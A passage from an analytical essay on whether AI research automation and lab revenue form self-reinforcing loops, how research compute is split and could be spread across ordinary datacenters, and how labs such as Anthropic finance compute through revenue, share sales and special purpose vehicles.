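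Research automation adds to the financial loops only if the improvements it produces attract further funding. If investors instead doubled a lab's budget because interest rates fell, its research would go faster, but its next improvement would bring in no more money than before. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the technical loop without the financial ones and finds that more compute or spending can likewise speed up progress without making the loop amplify itself.

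### Putting numbers on the loops

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. One ECI point is about the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Their estimate of the core loop multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, which suggests that 1% more research effort has led to about 1% more efficiency. The second is the effect of algorithms on capability. They use 6.5 because multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has added about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The third is how much one ECI point increases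 research productivity. The product of the three reaches 1 when this increase is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the core loop contributes roughly 0.6 and the financial loops would have to contribute the other 0.4.

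Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. At 2 times, the core loop would be below 0.3, so the financial loops would have to contribute more than 0.7 for the total to reach 1.

On the other hand, the core loop may be getting stronger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic staff's estimates of the speedup had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The increase is uncertain because the two surveys covered different groups, and the earlier one included only 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent.

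The AI Futures Project also reported that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Neither group calculates a value for the financial loop through training, but combining this figure with the estimate of 6.5 points gives a rough one. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, and a 15-point gain has come with about ten times the revenue. In the model's terms, ε<sub>Y,C</sub> is about 0.15, and multiplying it by 6.5 gives about 1.

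Taken at face value, this means revenue grows in proportion to training compute. A lab could then keep buying more compute at a steady exponential rate without automated research. The core loop raises the total to 1.6. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, the financial loop through research adds nearly 0.7, for a total above 2.

That total is almost certainly too high. If it were right, AI progress would have been speeding up noticeably, but Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

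The most obvious error in the calculation is attributing all of the revenue growth to capability. Some of it came from businesses just beginning to adopt AI, and would have happened even if the models had stopped improving. The AI Futures Project names two other influences, the share of compute that labs use to serve customers and the profit they make on it. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group estimated that it was now growing five to seven times a year and expected growth to slow. Revenue growth has also varied without a matching change in the pace of capability gains. You and Bye's combined figures for OpenAI and Anthropic show revenue growing 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 7.5x in early 2026, while the best ECI score kept rising at the same pace. Using the combined 2025 growth rate in the calculation lowers the training loop from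 1 to about 0.7.

Higher revenue also need not bring higher profit or a proportional rise in compute spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was four times as high. Compute spending thus doubled twice while revenue doubled almost four times, whereas under the model's assumption the two would grow at the same rate. One company's results over one year are weak evidence, especially as Anthropic has signed contracts for far more compute than it now uses.

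Suppose that only half of the revenue growth was due to capability, which is an arbitrary guess, and that compute grows half as fast as revenue. The financial loops would then add about 0.4, bringing the total almost exactly to 1. Landing so close to 1 is a coincidence, and METR's lower estimates of the productivity gain would give a total of around 0.7. Still, if Anthropic's fourfold estimate is right, the financial loops could determine whether AI progress speeds itself up.

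The model's condition shows whether progress would eventually accelerate, but not how soon. In Burtsev's model, even unlimited research capacity cannot make the loop shorter than the time an improvement takes to produce a better successor. If each gain produces another 1.5 times as large, a six-month cycle multiplies gains by 2.25 per year, but a two-year cycle by only 1.22. A loop that includes raising money and building datacenters is probably closer to the two-year cycle.

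### What the accounts show

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to compare its growth with its progress in automating research. Fortune (2026) reported revenue of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion for the second. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The other quarterly figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from annual and half-year totals and published growth rates.

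| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | 75% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.1 billion | 50% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 130% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth slowed during 2025, rose sharply at the start of 2026, and fell in the third quarter. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this to the release of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold within a year before its growth slowed to threefold. The third-quarter slowdown fits this explanation, but one quarter is not enough to confirm it.

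OpenAI's growth has been less steady. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes its strong third quarter to new models, price cuts and a focus on AI agents. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion in late September, which does not fit the later accounts.

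The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable because, as You and Bye explain, Anthropic records the full price customers pay when they buy through cloud platforms, while OpenAI records only its own share.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what each company can afford. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion at OpenAI in the third quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue, so it depends on investors to keep buying compute at this rate.

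Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, and growth was somewhat faster in the second quarter than in the first. Its plans have grown much more than its spending. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) totals the contracts with named suppliers at about $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the spending rate of early 2026, $800 billion would pay for about 45 years of compute, but the contracts cover a much shorter period, so Anthropic expects its spending to rise steeply.

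The labs' own measures of research automation rose over the same period. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its tests, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than its human researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. More code isn't necessarily more research, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead in automation, but it still seems clear that automation is increasing.

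It is much harder to show that automation caused the increase in revenue and planned spending. A model that writes good code makes a lab's own researchers faster, and customers will also pay for it, so research automation and revenue can rise together even if automated research has contributed nothing to sales. If automation had made models improve faster, the ECI trend should have become steeper, but it had not by September 2026. Automation may have prevented a slowdown, since improvements tend to get harder to find. Preventing one would still have helped labs raise money, but the available data cannot confirm that this happened.

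Nesov was right that capable AI could bring in far larger budgets. So far, though, most of the increase seems to have come from sales of AI products and from investors who expect those sales to grow. Any extra funding due to automated research remains unproven.

### Can narrow skill pay for more compute?

Automated researchers might speed up algorithmic progress without producing much that customers want. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which creates economic value. The core loop needs only narrow capability, but the financial loops need broad capability. If automated research improved only narrow capability, algorithmic progress could keep accelerating while revenue barely changed, and the lab would have to fund its experiments from a budget that had stopped growing.

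Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that labs will have to deploy their models throughout the economy to find out what works. He says models become good at tasks they can practise, but most tasks leave no record to practise on. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, while there is no similar record of people running a company or negotiating with an armed group. Automated researchers in a datacenter could invent practice tasks, but he doubts they could tell whether a model was getting better at the real thing. As evidence, he cites coding benchmarks, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

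Reed may underestimate how much narrow skill is worth. Software development is one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically, and much of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. A lab can therefore pay for a lot of compute by selling skills similar to those its automated researchers use. Reed's argument is stronger for the period after that market matures. The payments company Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI, found that adoption rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. Its economist told Fortune (2026) that, apart from coding agents, labs had yet to build a product that makes most white-collar workers meaningfully more productive.

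Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. For example, an automated researcher trying to improve benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from much less data, which would help with many kinds of work. Reed would reply that a lab needs real problems to judge whether such a method works.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to research and development, and notes that much of that benefit went to firms that didn't pay for the research. US employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI company should therefore earn more by automating ordinary work than by selling automated scientists.

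This is a good argument about where customers' money will come from, but a lab doesn't have to sell its automated researchers. It can use them to build a better bookkeeping agent or customer-service system and earn money from ordinary work. Epoch AI also predicted that AI would automate much routine work before it could fully automate research. No lab has fully automated its research, so that prediction is still open, but AI research engineering has advanced faster than it might have suggested.

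Labs may still not capture the benefits of automating their research if several do it at about the same time, because each lab's rivals will also have better models to sell. A reader of the AI Futures Project objected to using revenue to forecast progress because competition can hold revenue down however capable the models become. OpenAI's recent price cuts show how this could happen. Customers would then get most of the benefit of automated research through lower prices, and the labs would have to persuade investors to pay for the next round of compute.

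## Why many ordinary datacenters can serve research

Nesov claimed that a lab can spread its research over many regular datacenters. Whether it can depends on how big its experiments are and how much data they would have to send between sites.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It put the total at about $5 billion, based on press reports about OpenAI's finances. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research compute cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. It estimated that the final runs for all released models cost about $500 million. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive, and its training probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months, which comes to roughly $400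 million at mid-range values.

Besides experiments, the remaining 90% includes generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The financial figures are partly projections, because they come from documents that investors saw in September 2024.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Two open projects have records of actual chip use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 or 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026)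 analyses the logs of Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the French lab Kyutai.

| Developer or model | Research compute, including final runs | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
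| Moshi | about 3 million chip-hours | under 4% |

The company figures are much less certain than the other two. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. The share falls to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out that model family's final runs. They also point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs and after failures. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

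Newer figures for the frontier labs separate research from serving customers, but not experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them for research and development. Leaked accounts are broadly consistent with this. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft, while its cost of revenue, mostly from serving customers, was $7.5 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training.

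Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, almost nine times the number of chips in the largest clusters when Nesov wrote. If final runs still took only a tenth of research compute, OpenAI had the equivalent of nearly 800,000 H100s for the rest of its research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading lab that is automating its research will use 35% of its total compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and 5–10% for running the AI researchers. This forecast suggests that automation would not make final runs the main use of compute.

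### How large the experiments are

Final runs can take a small share of compute even if many experiments are nearly as large as the final runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear how the frontier labs divide their compute among experiments, so the best evidence comes from smaller projects.

The Moshi logs cover 3,534 training runs. About 42% of the runs took less than one chip-day each and used almost no compute in total, while 13% used 89% of the compute. The 19 runs of more than three chip-years each used 30%. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The main model's final pretraining run took only about five chip-years, judging by the published shares. Kyutai therefore used nearly a third of this compute on runs more than half that size, though these presumably include the final run itself. This supports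 Ruthenis's emphasis on full-scale runs.

Kyutai could do so many large runs because Moshi is a small model. Five chip-years is less than two days' work for 1,000 chips. Kyutai was also trying something new, which takes more experiments. In total, Moshi's main model took about 40 times the compute of its final training, while the more conventional text model it was built on took about 6.5 times. A frontier lab can run fewer full-scale trials. If its final runs take 10% of its research compute, the other 90% would be enough for only nine repeats, with nothing left for smaller experiments.

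Many experiments are also on later stages of training, where even a full-scale run can be small. In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers refine a model with selected examples and practice problems. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the compute for Olmo 3's pretraining, but more than 91% at every post-training stage. The last stages of post-training for the largest reasoning model took about 97,000 chip-hours, or four days on 1,000 chips, so the team could have tested a new method at full scale in a small datacenter.

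According to an appendix in a book published by Manning, developing a post-training method can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. Developing Tülu 3, an earlier set of open models, took thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before the final one. Post-training runs at frontier labs are certainly larger, but the same reasoning applies as long as they remain much smaller than pretraining runs.

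These figures allow a rough estimate of how much research could be spread across datacenters. Suppose a frontier lab uses 10% of its research compute for final runs, and 30% of the rest for experiments more than half the size of a final run, as in the Moshi logs. If only the final runs and these large experiments need a giant site, the lab could do about 63% of its research elsewhere. One speech model is weak evidence, but the share of large experiments would have to be much higher to make ordinary datacenters useless.

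### A hundred runs on twenty sites

Suppose a lab wants to train a test model on 1,000 H100s for two months. Each chip can perform 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, but delays in moving data might hold it to 30% of that. In 60 days, the run performs

1,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.3 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took between 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the test run would be 3–15% as large. The test run would cost $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour.

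A site with 5,000 of these chips draws about 7.5 megawatts and can hold five such runs. Twenty such sites can hold 100 runs at once and have as many chips in total as a giant cluster of early 2025. No run has to wait for results from another, so the distance between sites does not slow the work.

A lab must still send training data to the site and get the finished model back, but neither transfer takes long. By a common rule of thumb, a lab trains a model on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter, so a run of this size would train a model with about 110 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, the tokens take up about 9 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can deliver in 12 minutes. The same link can return the finished weights, at two bytes per parameter, in 18 seconds. During the two months of training, the site needs to send little more than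 progress reports.

The arrangement fails when an experiment needs more chips than a site has. A site running all 5,000 of its chips for two months could perform 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than even the low estimate for training GPT-4o. A training run on the scale of GPT-4.5 would take the site more than four years.

Spreading the chips also delays the first results. A lab with all 100,000 chips at one site could in principle use them all for one run, finish it in about 14 hours, and use the result to design the next. After two months it would have the same 100 results. The lab with twenty sites could give each run a whole site, finish it in 12 days, and complete five rounds of 20 runs in that time.

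In practice, the giant site's advantage is smaller, because chips spend more time communicating when a lab splits a run over more of them. The run must also process more data per step, and beyond a certain point the extra data improves the model very little. But slow runs matter more when research is automated. If AI systems can read a result and plan the next experiment within an hour, most of the research time is spent waiting for runs to finish. A lab with automated researchers would therefore have more reason than today's labs to pay for large sites, even when its experiments fit into small ones.

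### What has to travel between sites

Work that produces only text is as easy to move as independent experiments. The Olmo 3 team trained its models on Nvidia chips in Texas, but generated training data on Frontier, a government supercomputer with AMD chips. Generating that data took 4.9 million chip-hours, although each AMD chip did less work per hour than an H100.

Automated researchers also mostly exchange text and code with the rest of the lab. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 12 H100s around the clock, though the researcher was probably using fewer because customer prices include a profit margin. These chips could be at almost any site that can run the model.

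| Work | What the sites exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experiments | Training data, results and sometimes weights | At the start and end of a run |
| Research agents and data generation | Text and code | Continuously, in small amounts |
| Reinforcement learning | Text to the training site, new weights back | Every few minutes |
| Pretraining with rare exchanges | Changes to all the weights | Every few hundred steps |
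| Ordinary pretraining | Changes to all the weights | Every step, often within seconds |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts. Morrison and colleagues report that this generation used 87% of the energy in the final post-training stages of the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. The chips that adjusted the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for more attempts.

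Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, which is still very little data. The training program processed about 18.7 billion tokens in total, or about 75 gigabytes. Sending the new weights back is more demanding. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes and take five seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Those of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes and take almost three minutes.

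The sites that generate attempts can keep using the old weights until the new ones arrive. Attempts from a slightly outdated model are less useful for training, but the difference can be small. The Olmo 3 team let generation and training run at their own pace, and replaced the weights while attempts were still in progress. It did this within one cluster, which shows that the method tolerates delays but not that it works over long distances. Prime Intellect, a start-up that develops distributed training, tested the method over long distances in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on attempts from machines around the world.

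### Training one model at several sites

A single pretraining run is much harder to divide. In the simplest method, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites average their gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, so that all the copies stay identical. With a trillion weights at two bytes each, a site has to send and receive 2 terabytes (16 terabits), which takes 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second.

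The calculations in each step may take less time than the exchange. Suppose two sites have 100,000 H100s between them and process 60 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at 30% utilization the chips finish a step's calculations in 12 seconds. If they then wait 16 seconds for the exchange, they work for only 12 of every 28 seconds. Most large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which shortens the calculations but not the exchange, so the chips are idle for a larger share of the time.

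Companies can reduce the waiting by building faster links, compressing the gradients, or sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating the rest. Microsoft has said it intends to train models across its Fairwater sites, which are in several regions and each connect hundreds of thousands of chips. But these are giant sites with expensive links between them, not the ordinary datacenters Nesov had in mind.

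Google DeepMind researchers introduced a different approach, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without contacting the others, then shares how far its weights have moved from their starting values. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the common starting weights, and begin the next round from the updated weights. With 500 steps between exchanges, the two sites in the example would work for 100 minutes and then wait for 16 seconds, so they would be idle less than 0.3% of the time. Even over a link a tenth as fast, that figure would stay below 3%.

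The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their changes may not combine well. In the 2023 experiments, training with eight copies that exchanged changes every 500 steps worked as well as ordinary training, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. Google researchers later tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the penalty for using several copies shrank as the models grew.

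In 2024, Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, one twenty-fifth of the number in a single test run in the twenty-site example. The method works for small models, but a lab would take a considerable risk by relying on these results for the final run of a frontier model.

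### Lockwood's case against giant supercomputers

Lockwood (2026) goes further than Nesov, arguing in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that even final training runs no longer need giant sites. Before he joined the data-storage company VAST, Lockwood worked on large training systems at Microsoft, including one that trained a massive model.

Lockwood begins with GPT-4, whose success in 2023 persuaded Microsoft and OpenAI that a bigger supercomputer would produce a much better model. Microsoft built the machine, and OpenAI used it to train a model that it released in February 2025 and had withdrawn by July. Lockwood doesn't name the model, but the dates match GPT-4.5. The model cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. Assuming similar profit margins, he estimates that each copy needed about 120 chips, compared with eight for GPT-4o.

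Meanwhile, OpenAI's first reasoning model had been a great success. OpenAI never described the machine that trained it, but Lockwood infers from the release dates that the machine was smaller and older than the one that trained GPT-4.5. He concludes that developers now gain more from better methods than from larger models. He thinks companies are still finishing giant sites mainly because they committed to them years ago. Microsoft, for example, bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out.

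Lockwood describes his account as a mixture of fact, extrapolation and editorialising, and parts of it are weak. OpenAI may have charged a high price for GPT-4.5 because it was short of chips. The comparison with the first reasoning model is also misleading, because OpenAI probably built that model by training GPT-4o further. Epoch AI assumes that this added 1% to 30% to the compute used for the base model. A small machine may have been enough only because a larger one had already trained the base model.

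One disappointing model also doesn't show that size has stopped helping. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Labs kept adding chips while their largest runs stayed small, so Epoch AI thinks training runs could grow quickly again.

Lockwood's best evidence is a set of about two dozen recent production training runs, most of which took hours or days on moderately sized clusters. He doesn't identify the developers, so the runs may be weak evidence about frontier labs. But they suggest that much commercial training now fits in the kind of datacenter Nesov described.

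He also concedes that large clusters save time. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips could take three days on 100,000, for about the same total rent. Engineers don't have to monitor the run around the clock for weeks, and a lab finds out much sooner if the model has gone wrong. These are good reasons to want a large site even if a smaller one could eventually train the same model.

Labs can spread their smaller experiments across datacenters whether or not Lockwood is right about final runs. If he is right, near-frontier experiments don't need giant sites either, so site size matters very little for research.

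### Which ordinary datacenters will do

A site needs suitable chips as well as enough of them. To generate each token, a model's chips have to read its weights from memory, and if the weights are spread over several chips, those chips must also combine their results many times. Eight H100s in one server can do this quickly because the connections between them are very fast. Together they have 640 gigabytes of memory, but a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes. That model would need at least four such servers, and the slower connections between servers would delay every token.

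Adding more H100 servers lets a lab generate more texts at once, but it doesn't make any single text finish sooner, because a model has to write each token before it can start the next. This matters for reinforcement learning and automated researchers, since an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes five minutes at 100 tokens per second but 25 minutes at 20.

Newer systems link more chips through fast connections. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack, and for this purpose they can work almost like one large chip. Google has connected much larger groups of its own chips for years. These connections need to reach only across a rack or a group of racks, so a small site with modern equipment can run a large model as fast as a giant campus.

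But many older datacenters cannot house this equipment. A rack of 72 linked chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while an H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and can use air cooling. A building designed for about 10 kilowatts per rack can take H100 servers, but would need new power and cooling systems for the newer racks. The millions of H100s that Nesov counted are still useful for experiments on smaller models, but become less suitable for research that depends on running the largest ones.

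Using many sites also adds to a lab's costs. Each site needs its own copies of the data and software, and technicians to repair the machines. Some chips stand idle when runs do not fit neatly. A 5,000-chip site, for example, has room for only one 3,000-chip run, and the lab has to fill the other 2,000 chips with smaller runs. Suppliers may also offer different chips, and engineers may have to rewrite software they had tuned for Nvidia's.

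Lockwood says that one massive cluster is harder and more expensive to build than many smaller ones. In his experience, rare faults that testing missed appear once a huge run begins, and highly skilled staff have to fix them while the company pays for idle chips. Labs already accept some of the drawbacks of spreading out their computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

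Security may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Every site that runs an unreleased frontier model has a copy of its weights, and a thief needs to break into only one. Small experiments don't expose those weights, but their code may contain the lab's best ideas, which are much easier to steal than 2 terabytes of weights. A lab can keep its most capable models at a few well-guarded sites and send less sensitive experiments elsewhere. But automated researchers are likely to be among those models, so the lab may have to run them at the guarded sites even when other datacenters have spare chips.

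## How labs pay for compute, and where lenders hesitate

A lab that spreads its research over many rented sites still needs someone to pay for the buildings and chips. The money can come from its customers, investors who buy its shares, its cloud partners' profits, or lenders who accept a promise of future rent as security. These loans have grown quickly since late 2025, but many lenders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026.

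### Revenue and shares

Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its whole compute bill. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that serving paying customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion. Revenue was $16.3 billion, but other costs, such as staff and marketing, left Anthropic with a small operating loss.

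The contracts Anthropic has signed are much larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month from around December 2026. That is twice what it spent each month on all compute in the first half of the year.

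Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, and it would have to grow by about 25% just to cover the five contracts. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Selling shares can cover such a gap for a while. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that alongside its initial public offering (IPO) in November, Anthropic privately sold another $26 billion of shares, mostly to chip makers and cloud companies. The co-founders sold about $2 billion of the public shares, so the company raised roughly $105 billion from the two sales before fees. Together with the $131 billion it already had, this would pay for the five contracts for more than two years even if Anthropic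 had no revenue.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It still makes heavy losses, and it has put off its own IPO until at least 2027, so it has to raise money privately.

### What the cloud partners can pay

For most of the AI boom, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) have bought the hardware and rented it to the labs. Hindustan Times noted in its account of the prospectus that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it.

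Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, put the datacenter capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $130.65 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up 71% from a year earlier. Forecasts rose during the year. In May, the bond investor PIMCO gave a consensus estimate for the five largest hyperscalers of nearly $690 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. By September, the bank UBS expected about $940 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Inc. Russia (2026), although UBS may have counted different companies.

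Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for nearly all of this spending from their own earnings. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, this shielded AI construction from credit market conditions. In late 2025, their capex began to exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in before investment. The companies raised over $100 billion of new debt.

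Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, makes a similar estimate in a Brookings Institution paper quoted by Mint. He expects the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. He says their own cash is still substantial but can no longer finance the planned pace of investment. West cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

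The hyperscalers therefore still have money, but they need outside investors to fund part of any further increase in spending. This makes labs more dependent on lenders, even when their cloud partners are very profitable.

Reported debt shows only part of what the hyperscalers owe. According to Inc. Russia, Goldman Sachs estimates that the five largest have $1.7 trillion of lease commitments, and that about three-quarters of the contracts have not yet taken effect. They have another $1.9 trillion of commitments to buy equipment and services, of which $685 billion falls due by the end of 2027. Adding these sums to the debt would count some spending twice, because the companies' capex plans already include part of it.

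Van Nieuwerburgh argued in *Data Centers*, his slides for a March 2026 talk, that the new ways of financing AI increase total borrowing and make the risks harder to see, while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. The Anthropic case is an example of such an arrangement.

### Borrowing through a company that owns the chips

A lab can use new chips without borrowing the money to buy them itself. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, describes a common arrangement for hyperscalers in which the partners create a company for a single project, called a special purpose vehicle. This company borrows money, acquires the assets and leases them to the hyperscaler, then repays its lenders from the rent. The hyperscaler avoids a large upfront payment and keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet.

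Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of one such buildout. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was then under $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had raised in connection with the plan.

The largest part pays for chips. A vehicle named AI XPV Platform raised $34.5 billion in commitments from investors led by Apollo-managed funds and including Blackstone and global banks. It is buying more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the value of the chips that secure it. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

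The debt has three tranches, or slices, which give investors different claims on the rent and the chips.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

A backstop is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' losses if the tenant stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has promised this for A1 and A2, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment and pay these investors what they are still owed.

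Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $32 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would get back their $30 billion, the B investors would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would have to pay $15 billion and the B investors would lose everything. The real sums should be smaller, since the lenders release the money gradually and Anthropic's rent pays down the debt.

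The B investors demanded 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 investors, which on $24 billion comes to $660 million a year before any principal is repaid. Epoch AI treats this as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to A2, because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors. Some investors were willing to lend with only Anthropic's rent and the chips backing the loan, but they supplied just 13% of the money.

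### Five sites at once

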